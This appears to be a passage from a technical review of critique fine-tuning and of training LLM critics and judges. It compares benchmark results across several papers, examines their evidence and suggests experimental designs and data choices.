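Most of the questions came from WebInstruct, a collection drawn from educational and quiz websites. About 65% of the collection is maths. Language models had extracted and tidied the answers, but nobody had checked them, and GPT-4o judged about 56% of those in the main dataset correct. That dataset has 50,000 items, so one pass in batches of 512 takes about 98 updates. Wang and colleagues compared CFT with ordinary SFT on three datasets of 50,000 examples each, one with the original answers, one with answers that GPT-4o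 had approved, and one with answers that GPT-4o wrote itself. The scores are averages over six maths tests.

| Student | Untrained | Original answers | Approved answers | GPT-4o's answers | GPT-4o's critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 35.1 | 40.4 | 50.4 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4 | 20.2 | 38.2 | 36.8 | 48.6 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3 | 16.1 | 21.8 | 24.0 | 27.5 |

CFT beat the best SFT student by 6.7, 10.4 and 3.5 points. GPT-4o wrote the training text for both of the last two columns, so the difference between them can't be due to a stronger writer.

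Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved outside maths, rising from 31.0 to 39.4 on GPQA (graduate-level science) and from 39.3 to 47.5 on MMLU-Pro (broad academic knowledge). But WebInstruct covers some of the same subjects, and Wang and colleagues give no scores on these tests for the students trained on answers.

### What the ablations rule out

Critiques are often longer than answers, so Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on critiques about as long as ordinary SFT answers. The model averaged 55.2, well above the 50.4 it averaged when trained on GPT-4o's answers. Length therefore accounts for at most a small part of the gain.

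The source of the noisy answers made little difference. Training on critiques of the student's own answers gave a score of 55.1, against 57.1 for critiques of the WebInstruct answers. Using a weaker teacher, GPT-4o-mini, to write the critiques lowered the score more, to 52.0, but this was still slightly better than training on GPT-4o's answers.

CFT models scored 53.3 when trained on MetaMathQA and 53.2 when trained on NuminaMath, while SFT models scored 37.5 and 47.3. These gaps overstate the benefit of critiques, because the SFT models trained on the datasets' original answers, so the comparison also includes the effect of using a better model to write the training text. On WebInstruct, the same kind of comparison gives a 22-point gap, and using SFT answers written by GPT-4o closes about 70% of it.

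Adding 50,000 good solutions from AceMath, a curated maths collection, lowered the average to 54.8 when they were mixed with the critiques and to 51.6 when the model trained on them afterwards. Wang and colleagues checked 50 of the critiques by hand and found inaccuracies in about 20%. The critiques helped despite these errors, which fits the earlier finding that students can learn a good deal from wrong traces.

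### Problems with the evidence

Wang and colleagues chose each student's best checkpoint by its score on MATH-500, a subset of the MATH benchmark, and then reported results on MATH. To see how much this matters, we can leave MATH out of the averages, which makes CFT's lead over the best SFT student 6.6 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 9.0 on Qwen2.5-7B and 2.1 on DeepSeek-Math-7B. The choice of checkpoint evidently doesn't explain the Qwen results, but little of the lead remains outside the Qwen family. Two of the five remaining tests have only 30 and 40 questions, so a two-point lead could easily be due to chance.

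The claim about instruction following is also better supported by one benchmark than the other. On IFEval, the CFT student scored 0.335 and Qwen's official instruction-tuned maths model scored 0.333, a difference of about two instructions in more than 800. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades conversations out of ten, the CFT student scored 6.49 and the official model 5.49. That is a real difference, but the official model specialises in maths, so it is fairly easy to beat at general conversation.

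A more basic problem is that a critique can contain a solution, because a critic often has to work out the right answer to explain why another is wrong. In one example, the student answer is that mitosis produces eggs and sperm, and GPT-4o's critique includes the correction that meiosis does. A model trained on this critique is trained to state the correct fact as well as to spot the mistake.

### Critiques of a single problem

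In a follow-up study, *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Nie and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a single maths problem, about the pressure of wind on a sail. Ten models each wrote ten solutions. Seven teacher models then criticised all 100 solutions, and 600 critiques remained after filtering. The SFT comparison used 600 correct solutions to the same problem by the same seven teachers. The researchers also trained students by SFT on a full set of 40,900 problems, and took the scores for one-problem RL from an earlier study. All scores are averages over six maths tests.

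| Student | Untrained | SFT, one problem | SFT, full set | RL, one problem | CFT, one problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 21.1 | 18.5 | 22.2 | 33.8 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.3 | 22.9 | 28.9 | 40.2 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.1 | 24.6 | 25.8 | not tested | 36.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 15.4 | 16.5 | 19.0 | 21.7 |

This time the researchers chose checkpoints on 500 problems that don't appear in MATH-500, which removes the earlier overlap. The reported gain of 14.9 points is still somewhat overstated. Another group's more careful evaluation of Qwen2.5-Math-7B before this training gave 32.2 instead of 27.3, which would reduce the gain by a third. The sail problem also gave the best result of the four problems the researchers tried, and the other three gave 36.3 to 38.7.

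One problem can't teach a model much mathematics, so most of the gain must come from abilities the student already had. One of the printed training examples supports this. The solution reaches $V^3 = 2048$ and gives the wind speed as 12, although the cube root of 2048 is about 12.7. The critique checks this answer, miscalculates $4 \times 1728 / 256$ as 32 instead of 27, and concludes that the solution is completely correct. If many of the 600 critiques are like this one, the student can't be learning reliable error detection from them.

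The results on logic puzzles suggest the same. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 5.0% on a test of ambiguous pronouns. Training on critiques of one pronoun problem raised its score to 24.2%, while training on critiques of one problem about dates and times raised it to 28.3%. Since training on a different task helped at least as much, the model probably learned something general, such as working through a question and giving a usable answer.

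The results in the SFT column don't rule out solutions as the source of the improvement. The SFT student was trained on an identical prompt 600 times, while the CFT student's prompts contained 100 different solutions. The teachers were also instructed to give a correct solution whenever the one they were critiquing was wrong, so many of the critiques contain one.

### Independent tests

The most direct outside test is by Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on WebInstruct questions and averaged its scores over five maths tests and three tests of wider reasoning.

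| Training data | Maths | Wider reasoning | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3 | 29.9 | 76.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B's answers | 43.7 | 31.9 | 77.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B's critiques | 41.5 | 32.4 | not reported |
| GPT-4o's critiques (the original CFT data) | 43.5 | 36.4 | 55.6 |

When the same teacher wrote both, training on critiques worked less well than training on answers in maths and about equally well elsewhere. Training on GPT-4o's critiques worked clearly better on wider reasoning, but no student trained on GPT-4o's answers, so the gain could be due to GPT-4o rather than to the use of critiques. The drop of 21 points on IFEval is the most worrying result. It doesn't contradict the small IFEval gain that Wang and colleagues found, because they started from a base model with little instruction-following ability to lose.

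A second student model, S1.1-3B, had already trained on reasoning traces. Fine-tuning it on critiques lowered its average maths score slightly, from 39.7 to 38.9, while fine-tuning it on the same teacher's answers raised the average to 41.7. The 39.7 is calculated from the model's five scores, because the printed average of 35.4 doesn't match them.

The gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B did replicate. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues tested the published CFT model and got 48.9 on five tests, close to the original 50.2. They also trained a student on critiques by S1.1-32B, which raised the average from 27.8 to 42.2 (again calculated from the individual scores; the paper prints 46.9). This comparison includes no student trained on solutions, so it confirms that critiques help Qwen without showing whether they help more than solutions do.

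The training settings may explain some of CFT's poor results. Raising the learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.000005, the rate in the original paper, lowered a CFT student's average from 39.3 to 30.1. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues also used batches of 64 instead of 512, so they made eight times as many updates per pass. They were also presenting a rival method, so they had more reason to tune it than CFT.

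The rival method puts the question, the student's flawed answer and the critique in the prompt, and trains the student to write a corrected solution. With S1.1-32B as the teacher, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 49.0 this way, against 42.2 with CFT. With this method, Llama reached 46.9 in maths and kept nearly all of its IFEval score. Training a student to correct its answers using critiques may therefore work better than training it to write the critiques.

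Two other groups tested CFT or a close variant. In *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested such training on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Qwen3.5-4B solved 44.2% without further training and 46.0% after training on a separate teacher's critiques of its attempts. It solved 47.0% after training to imitate its own attempts, with no check on whether they worked, and 49.2% with the researchers' own method, which trains the model only on its own explanations of its finished attempts. One percentage point is five issues, so the order of the middle two scores is uncertain, but the results show no sign of a special advantage for a teacher's critiques.

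The more favourable result is for models that already reason at length. In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had each model criticise its own solutions, then trained it on the critiques that agreed with the answer key. The control was training on the same number of the model's own correct solutions. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's average score rose from 58.5 to 59.1 after training on solutions and to 61.7 after training on critiques. The 14-billion-parameter version rose from 68.1 to 68.6 and 69.8 respectively, while the 1.5-billion-parameter version hardly changed. Light and colleagues point out that these self-written critiques can include corrected derivations and final answers, so the control doesn't separate the effect of learning to criticise from that of learning to solve. The benefit may also depend on the kind of critique, since Wang,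 Nie and colleagues report mixed results from single-problem CFT on models already strong at reasoning.

### Critiques against corrections

*Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating the effect of training on critiques from that of training on corrected actions. It studies agents, models that act over many steps by calling tools or clicking on pages. Four student models attempted customer-service and online-shopping tasks. An expert model then marked each wrong action, explained the mistake and gave a better action. The student's mistake stayed in the prompt, followed by a message asking for an explanation and a correction. The researchers trained separate students to write only the corrected action, only the critique, or both.

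Training on critiques alone beat training on corrections alone in all eight combinations of student and task, by 5.0 points on average. The lead was 17.7 points in one combination and averaged 3.1 in the other seven. Training on both was best in most cases. The students weren't asked to criticise anything at test time, so training on critiques changed how they did the tasks themselves.

This is good evidence that a critique can teach something a bare correction doesn't, but weaker evidence that the benefit comes from learning to find errors. A critique can also reveal the right action, and the expert had seen the reference actions and the scoring criteria. When the expert lacked that information, the success rate after training on both critique and correction fell by 7.5 points on average. A critique also usually has more tokens than a tool call, and the comparison doesn't control for length.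 The test tasks were new but came from the same domains as the training tasks, so the result isn't evidence of generalisation to new subjects.

### A placebo for criticism

İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, used a placebo control to separate the effect of a criticism's content from the effect of receiving any criticism. The study used code models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and İşcan fixed the decision rules before running the experiments. Each model had four attempts at each hard programming task, and a task counted as solved if any attempt passed the public tests.

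In one test, the retry prompt contained error patterns learned from earlier failures. The placebo prompt kept the layout but removed the relevant content. The models solved 10 of 40 tasks with the real content and 12 with the placebo. In the other test, İşcan trained adapters, which are small add-on weights, on error information. The placebo adapter was trained on the same information, but with the errors assigned to the wrong tasks. The model solved 8 tasks with the real adapter, 10 with the placebo, and 8 with no adapter.

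The content of the criticism had no detectable effect in either test. This doesn't prove that content never matters, and İşcan explicitly doesn't claim that the real and placebo versions are equivalent. A difference of two tasks could easily be due to chance. The real adapter also did no better than no adapter, so there was no benefit to explain by comparing it with the placebo. The models were very small, the adapters were trained on only a few hundred examples, and the aim was to repair failed code, so this is not a test of CFT itself. Its main value here is the placebo comparison, which the CFT experiments lack.

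Kapusuzoglu and colleagues ran a similar control on their rival method and did find an effect. They kept the flawed answers and target solutions fixed and changed only the critique in the training prompt. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, students averaged 31.7 with relevant critiques, 26.7 with a fixed generic sentence and 18.3 with critiques of unrelated problems. On MATH-500 the scores were much closer, at 55.5, 54.0 and 53.3. So the critique's content matters at least somewhat when the critique is in the prompt.

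Light and colleagues found a hint that the content of an explanation also matters when the student writes it. For a single update, they doubled the weight of certain parts of the explanations in the loss. The solve rate was 54.4% with extra weight on the corrections, 54.2% with extra weight on the evidence, and 50.6% with equal weights. They measured this on 64 of the training problems, so it is weak evidence about performance on new ones.

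### Three explanations and a way to separate them

Wang and colleagues favour the explanation that a student that learns to spot mistakes in other solutions may avoid them in its own. Their follow-up test gives this little support. When the CFT student criticised and revised its answers, it scored 77.2 or 77.9 on MATH, depending on the procedure, compared with 78.8 when it answered directly at the same sampling temperature. In *RefCritic* (2025), critics trained on about 10,000 critiques also brought little improvement when another model used their advice. A student might still use the skill while solving, without writing out a critique, but then it should also be good at judging new solutions, and Wang and colleagues don't report whether it is.

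Critiques may instead help because they contain extra solutions. This fits the success of training on corrected solutions when the model is also shown the flawed answer. It doesn't explain why Qwen improved less from training on GPT-4o's plain answers than on GPT-4o's critiques, unless a solution is more useful when shown with a mistake.

The remaining possibility is that CFT's format suits the student better. SFT on a teacher's answers replaces the student's own way of solving problems, while CFT uses a different kind of prompt and may leave it mostly intact. CFT still trains the student to check steps and reach a conclusion. This would explain why one problem is enough, why inaccurate critiques do little harm and why the largest gains are on Qwen models, which seem to have a lot of ability that light training can bring out. Wang, Nie and colleagues cite a finding that even random rewards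 in RL improved Qwen2.5-Math but not Llama. If some test problems leaked into Qwen's pretraining data, that would add to the effect.

An experiment to separate the three explanations would need one set of questions and noisy answers, one teacher, targets of equal length and several runs per condition. Every student's prompt would contain the question and a noisy answer, and only the target would change. The table gives the result that each explanation predicts, relative to training on full critiques.

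| Target | If error-finding matters | If solutions matter | If format matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique with every correction removed | Keeps the gain | Loses it | Keeps the gain |
| Critique of a different answer to the same question | Loses it | Keeps the gain | Keeps the gain |
| The teacher's solution, with no critique | Loses it | Keeps the gain | Keeps most of it |

The last two explanations differ only in the first row, so removing the corrections thoroughly would be important. The experiment should include a base model from outside the Qwen family and measure how well each student solves problems and judges new solutions.

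For now, CFT is worth piloting when the student is a Qwen base model and the developer has many questions with unchecked answers. The pilot should include a student trained on the same teacher's answers, because several published comparisons lack that baseline. For a model that already follows instructions, putting the critique in the prompt and training on the corrected solution is safer.

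## Training a critic or judge for use on new tasks

Critique Fine-Tuning aims to train a better problem solver, but developers often want the critic itself, to check answers, choose between them or help another model revise. On new questions and responses, a critic can do well by one measure and badly by another.

### Three ways to score a critic

The simplest measure of a critic is whether its verdict is right. A stricter one is whether it finds the real error, since a critic can reject a wrong solution for a bad reason. A third is whether a model's answer improves when the model revises it after reading the critique, but this depends on the model as well as the critic.

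In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained two critics from Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems and tested them on TheoremQA, which covers maths, computing, physics and finance. They trained one critic only with SFT on 6,000 critiques and the other with SFT followed by two stages of RL. In each test, a solver answered the question, the critic commented, and the solver answered again.

| Critic | Final accuracy, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as solver | Verdict accuracy | Final accuracy, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as solver | Verdict accuracy |
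|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.63 | – | 21.38 | – |
| SFT only | 29.75 | 24.38 | 21.63 | 23.00 |
| SFT and RL | 30.38 | 51.13 | 23.50 | 46.63 |

With the smaller solver, both critics seem to have raised the score by eight or nine points, and the final scores differ by about five questions out of 800, even though the RL critic's verdicts were right twice as often as the other critic's.

Neither critic was a good judge of these answers. The smaller solver was right 21.63% of the time, so a critic that approved everything would score 21.63 and one that rejected everything would score 78.37. If $a$ is the share of right answers that a critic approves and $b$ the share of wrong answers that it rejects, then

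$$\text{verdict accuracy} = 0.2163\,a + 0.7837\,b$$

The SFT critic rejected between 3.5% and 31% of the wrong answers. The lower figure assumes it approved every right answer, and the higher figure assumes it approved none. The same calculation gives 38% to 65% for the RL critic. On MATH-500, which resembles the training data, the SFT critic scored much higher, at 83.4, but approving every answer would have scored 84.6 because the solver was right 84.6% of the time. The RL critic scored 93.0.

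The critic let most errors through, so much of the eight-point gain in accuracy probably came from the solver's second attempt, which it makes after every critique, even an approving one. Results with the larger solver support this, since the same SFT critic judged its answers about equally badly but raised its score by only 0.25 points. The experiment has no control in which the solver simply tries again, and without one the score after revision is weak evidence of the critic's quality.

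A critic can also raise a revision score by solving the problem itself. In *DeepCritic*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as a critic for a 7-billion-parameter solver, and the solver's MATH500 score rose from 74.0 to 80.0 after revision. They had told the critic to stop at the first error, but it often continued and gave the right answer, so they list this result separately as biased.

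### Early judges and their scoring schemes

The first open judges, from 2023, seemed to match GPT-4 at a fraction of the cost. Huang and colleagues tested four of them on each other's test sets. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained to compare two responses, Prometheus to grade one at a time, and Auto-J to do both. In the table, the first three columns of scores are percentages and the last is a correlation with reference grades.

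| Judge | JudgeLM's test (pairs) | PandaLM's test (pairs) | Auto-J's test (pairs) | Prometheus's test (single grades) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.40 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.42 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.61 |
| Prometheus-13B | 24.6 | 29.0 | 16.2 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.74 |

On its own test, each judge came fairly close to GPT-4 or beat it. Performance dropped most when a judge had to switch between comparing and grading. Judges trained to compare pairs lost less performance on other tests of pairs, and Auto-J even beat PandaLM on PandaLM's test.

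Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning turned general models into classifiers for one task. They trained DeBERTa, a much smaller model that outputs only a label, on JudgeLM's data, and it scored 81.3 on JudgeLM's test, about one point lower than JudgeLM itself. It did much worse on Auto-J's test, so this near match doesn't hold on every test. Other results also support the conclusion. When the researchers asked JudgeLM and PandaLM to explain before scoring, both kept to their usual output format. When the wrong response in a pair was the better written one, the four fine-tuned judges picked the right response only 17% to 47% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4 picked it 64% to 77% of the time.

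Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*, had already tried to make their judge less sensitive to format. They added copies of training examples with the two responses swapped, to reduce the judge's preference for whichever came first. With 3,500 examples and a 7-billion-parameter model, the judge gave the same verdict in both orders 78.9% of the time, up from 73.5% without the swapped copies. Its agreement with GPT-4, which had written the training judgements, rose only from 75.9% to 76.5%.

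Reference answers caused a similar problem. A judge trained without them agreed with GPT-4 75.9% of the time, but only 73.1% when the prompt included a reference, although a reference should make judging easier. A judge trained with references reached 80.2%. Zhu and colleagues then trained a judge with references in only some of the examples. This judge scored 80.4% with references and 76.9% without.

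Both remedies work by putting the expected change into the training data. They take little effort and are worth copying, but they can't prepare a judge for a change nobody anticipated, such as grading a single response after being trained only on pairs. They also improved agreement less than scale did. Training on 100,000 examples raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's agreement to 83.7%, and a 33-billion-parameter judge reached 85.4% with only 3,500.

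### DeepCritic's two rounds of criticism

Newer critics tend to reason at length before giving a verdict, and RL now plays a larger part in their training. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites several examples from 2025, including RM-R1, that use RL to train models to state their rewards in words. DeepCritic is a well-documented case because its SFT and RL results are reported separately.

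Yang and colleagues noticed that ordinary models asked to criticise a maths solution mostly repeat its steps and agree with them. To get better critiques, they built each one in stages, using solutions from PRM800K, a dataset in which people had marked each step right or wrong.

1. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct reads the problem and the whole solution but criticises only one step at a time, up to the first wrong one.
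2. The same model then reads its own critique of each step. It either checks the step by another method or looks for a flaw in the critique. It does this 16 times, and the researchers keep one attempt whose verdict matches the human label.
3. They discard the whole solution unless every step has such an attempt.
4. The model merges the two critiques of each step into one text that reads as if it had checked the step, paused and checked again.

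This produced about 4,500 critiques of whole solutions, containing 27,806 critiques of single steps. The first verdict was wrong for 1,303 of those steps (4.7%), and for 14% of the steps that contained an error. In most of the data, therefore, the second check confirms the first verdict rather than corrects it.

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these critiques and tested it on six sets of maths solutions. For a wrong solution the critic has to name the first wrong step, and for a right one it has to say that there is no error. The combined score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies:

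$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{accuracy on wrong} \times \text{accuracy on right}}{\text{accuracy on wrong} + \text{accuracy on right}}$$

A critic that approves everything scores 100 on right solutions and 0 on wrong ones, so its F1 is 0. Each column of the table shows averages over the six sets.

| Critic | Wrong solutions | Right solutions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, no further training | 21.9 | 83.9 | 34.1 |
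| After SFT | 40.6 | 82.3 | 54.1 |
| After SFT, then RL on automatic labels | 53.4 | 78.5 | 63.5 |
| After SFT, then RL on human labels | 56.9 | 81.9 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct (the teacher) | 39.9 | 92.6 | 54.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 50.3 | 87.2 | 63.4 |

SFT nearly doubled the share of errors that the critic located. The critic became as good as its teacher at locating errors, though it more often reported errors in correct solutions. This problem appeared on harder questions. The share of correct solutions that the critic approved rose from 82.4% to 92.7% on school maths problems from GSM8K, but fell from 86.4% to 76.7% on olympiad problems.

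The SFT critic, trained on 4,500 careful critiques but without RL, scored nine points below R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had no training in criticism. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's training on reasoning traces seems to have carried over to finding errors in other models' work. This makes an existing reasoning model the natural baseline for any new critic. All six tests are maths, so these results don't show how the critics would do in another subject.

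A critic can also name the right step but explain the error poorly. In the paper's long worked example, a solution claims that the remainders of $2^n$ and $2^{n+1}$ on division by 5 multiply to give the remainder of $2^{n+2}$. This is false for $n = 0$, where the product is 2 and the remainder of $2^2$ is 4. The RL-trained critic restates the rule but checks a slightly different one, approves the step, and places the first error in the next step.

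### What RL should reward

Yang and colleagues gave a reward of 1 when the critic's final judgement was right and 0 otherwise. They used either 40,700 examples with human labels or 14,200 with automatic ones. To label a wrong solution automatically, they cut it off after each step and had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct finish it several times. They marked a step as the first error if every attempt failed from that step and all later ones, and more than half succeeded from each earlier step. These labels record whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct can still reach the answer, which only approximates whether the step is valid. The automatic labels still produced most of the gain from RL.

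Xi and colleagues first tried rewarding the critic for what people want from it, a better revised answer. They based the reward either on whether the revised answer was right or on the difference in correctness between the first and second answers. These rewards differ only by the correctness of the first answer, which the critic can't influence, so their similar effects aren't surprising. The critics became cautious, protecting right answers but not helping the solver repair many wrong ones.

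A third version of the reward gave 1 when the solver corrected a wrong answer and 0.2 when it kept a right one. This made the critics push too hard for changes, so the solver corrected more wrong answers but kept making right ones wrong. With each of the three rewards, the critic got better at judging either right or wrong answers and worse at judging the other kind.

Xi and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages. The first rewards only a correct verdict. The second rewards a correct revised answer, keeps a smaller reward for the verdict, and penalises the critic for moving far from the first-stage model. For a 3-billion-parameter critic and solver on MATH, verdict accuracy rose from 66.5% after SFT to 78.7% after the first stage and 82.8% after the second. The solver's final accuracy rose from 44.2% to 45.9% and then 48.6%. When the second stage omitted the verdict reward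 and the penalty, verdict accuracy fell slightly from its first-stage level, to 77.7%, but the solver reached 47.3%, keeping most of its gain over SFT.

The gains were uneven on problems from outside the training sets. With 7-billion-parameter models, the solver's score on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, was 80.3 without a critic, 83.0 with the SFT critic and 89.7 with the RL critic. On TheoremQA, the scores were 19.4, 20.5 and 21.4. The larger gain on SVAMP is to be expected, because its problems are close to the school maths in the training data.

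### A larger critic that did worse

Some critics output only a number. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained one to estimate, while an agent works, the probability that it will fail. The training data came from two benchmarks, HotPotQA (questions that require several facts) and GAIA (tasks for a general assistant). The paper gives the size of the training set as both about 4,000 examples and 7,636 steps. Either way, the examples came from only 158 tasks, and each step's label came from the outcome of the whole run.

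The researchers measured the critics by AUROC, the chance that a critic gives a randomly chosen failure a higher failure score than a randomly chosen success. Random guessing scores 0.5. On new tasks from the same benchmarks, a critic built on a 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 0.936, and a 14-billion-parameter critic with the same training settings scored 0.905. Three other settings for the larger model gave 0.927, 0.901 and 0.752. The 0.752 came from the setting that trained the most parameters.

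Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the variety of the data limited performance, and the drop to 0.752 looks like overfitting. But they inferred this without testing it by varying the data. The gap between 0.936 and 0.927 is small enough that repeating the experiment might reverse it. With the same settings, the larger critic was slightly ahead on runs by one of the three agents, Qwen3-8B (0.986 against 0.982). The safer conclusion is that a larger model brought no benefit with this data, so a developer with a few hundred tasks should try a small critic first.

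### Written evaluations and bare scores

The output format may be another reason why size didn't help. Shan and colleagues trained critics to estimate how likely a solver was to finish a maths problem correctly, given part of its solution. A scalar critic outputs the estimate directly, while a generative critic writes an assessment before giving a whole number from 0 to 10. They trained both kinds at several sizes, ten times each. Scalar critics from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters had about the same error, even though the amount of data was tuned for each size. Generative critics had lower error at every size and improved as they got larger.

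They also tested both kinds on less familiar problems. The figures below are mean squared errors, so lower is better.

| Test problems | Shift from the training data | Scalar critic | Generative critic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | None | 0.0666 | 0.0531 | 20.3% |
| MATH-500 | Mild (easier maths) | 0.1311 | 0.0796 | 39.3% |
| AIME24 | Moderate (harder maths) | 0.0524 | 0.0249 | 52.5% |
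| GPQA | Large (science) | 0.0583 | 0.0300 | 48.5% |

In percentage terms, the generative critic's advantage was clearly larger on every unfamiliar set than on the familiar one, and it at least doubled on three of the four comparisons if the mild shift is rounded up. This is fairly good evidence that written evaluation generalises better to new data. However, a larger shift didn't make prediction harder, as both critics had lower error on AIME24 and GPQA than on the training distribution. Those sets may have been easier because a low estimate is nearly always right when a solver nearly always fails.

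Learning to write assessments did not by itself make the generative critic accurate. After SFT on assessments by GPT-5, its error was 0.137, close to GPT-5's own 0.129 and about twice the scalar critic's error on familiar problems. RL on actual outcomes then reduced the error to 0.051. GPT-5 can judge whether a step is sound, but not how often this particular solver recovers from a bad one. Zhu and colleagues' SFT judge also agreed with GPT-4 about as often when it explained its view before scoring as when it did so afterwards (75.5% against 75.9%), though explaining beforehand reduced its bias towards the first response.

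Shan and colleagues' generative critic predicts the success of unfinished work, so the result may not carry over to a judge of finished answers. The critic's prompt also included the solver's size and average success rate, but removing them after RL raised its error only to 0.058, so they explain little of its lead. A more practical objection is that training a solver with the generative critic took about 2.1 times as much computation per update as standard training with a scalar critic.

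### Acting on a correct verdict

Vasudev and colleagues' critic was accurate, but using it often made the agents worse. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On HotPotQA, the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, fell from 64.0% to between 34.7% and 38.5%, depending on the version. Another agent, GLM-4.7, at best matched its success rate without the critic. Every task that an agent failed because of the critic was one where it would otherwise have succeeded within its first two steps.

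The net effect depends on three rates. Let $p$ be the share of tasks that the agent fails on its own, $r$ the share of those failures that the critic's intervention turns into successes, and $d$ the share of successes that it turns into failures. Then

$$\Delta\text{success} = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

which is positive only when $p > d/(r+d)$. In a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores that was absent from the critic's training data, Qwen3-8B failed about 89% of tasks, with $r$ at about 0.12 and $d$ at about 0.56. The threshold is therefore 0.82, and the formula predicts a gain of 4.5 points. The best result in the full run of 202 tasks was a gain of 2.8. The estimate of $d$ rests on very few tasks, because the agent rarely succeeded alone, so a pilot like this is better at predicting the direction of the effect than its size.

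More informative feedback didn't reliably help. On HotPotQA, replacing the standard warning with an explanation written by the agent's own model raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it reached with no critic. The same change lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 36.7% to 24.7%. Even a perfect predictor that intervened only in runs that would fail would have added 4 to 8 points. Perfectly choosing the better of two finished runs would have added 7 to 11, so a good critic may be more useful for choosing between finished runs than for interrupting runs in progress.

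### Weak critics for stronger models

A critic used for oversight may have to help a model more capable than itself. In Xi and colleagues' experiment with the 72-billion-parameter solver, the 7-billion-parameter SFT critic barely changed the solver's accuracy on MATH-500 or TheoremQA. The RL critic raised accuracy from 79.1% to 80.3% on MATH-500 and from 21.4% to 23.5% on TheoremQA.

Yang and colleagues found a larger benefit with their best RL critic, also a 7-billion-parameter model. A solver ten times its size improved from 77.0% to 82.0% on MATH500 by revising the solutions that the critic rejected. Of the 500 answers, 35 changed from wrong to right and 10 from right to wrong. With the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as critic, the score fell slightly to 76.2%. The untrained critic also prompted the solver to try again, so a second attempt alone doesn't explain the gain. But the two critics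 rejected different solutions, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from better verdicts and how much from better advice.

Jin and colleagues, whose small critics slightly improved a stronger model on competition maths, also tested Phi-4-mini, with no special training, as a critic on GPQA. With one attempt per question, the larger Phi-4 improved from 50.5% to 52.0%, or about three questions. With sixteen attempts, the share of questions it answered correctly at least once rose from 83.8% to 90.4%. The second gain is hard to interpret because the questions are multiple choice, so a critique that only makes the model change its answer will also make it more likely to pick the right option at least once.

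The benefit disappeared when the researchers reused a critique that had turned a right answer wrong. The sixteen-attempt score was then 83.3%, compared with 87.4% for a randomly chosen critique. They therefore filter critiques before training on them, keeping only those that lead to a correct revised answer and are relevant and useful as guidance. Checking the answer alone would also keep an empty comment on an answer that was already right.

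These results make it plausible that a weak critic can help a stronger model, at least when the critic is good at recognising errors. But the evidence comes only from tasks with an answer key, which the researchers used either to train the critic or to pick out its good critiques.

### Choosing the data and the training method

The training data should contain responses like those the critic will judge. It should include answers from several current models, some of them stronger than the student, with new ones added when the models change. Singh and colleagues' judges trained on weak models' answers and lost accuracy on strong ones. For automatic labelling, it helps to drop problems that the solvers always or never get right, as Yang and colleagues did. The final answer isn't a safe label for a critic that has to judge the working, because some solutions reach the right answer through a faulty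 step. If the critic will both grade single responses and compare pairs, it should train on both, with the pairs in both orders.

The best balance of right and wrong responses is harder to settle because none of these experiments varied it alone. DeepCritic's counts imply that about nine in ten of its SFT solutions contained an error, although 85% of individual steps were right. A roughly equal split of whole responses is a reasonable start. The developer should then check accuracy on right and wrong responses separately and add more of the kind the critic judges poorly. Combined accuracy can make a critic that approves nearly everything look good, as happened on MATH-500.

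A critic's usefulness also depends on how often the solver is right, so a critic that helps one model can be unhelpful for a more accurate successor, even if the critic itself gets no worse. Suppose a critic rejects 60% of wrong answers and approves 80% of right ones. If the solver is right half the time, 1,000 answers produce 300 correct rejections and 100 false alarms. If the solver is right 90% of the time, they produce 60 correct rejections and 180 false alarms, so three in four rejections are mistaken.

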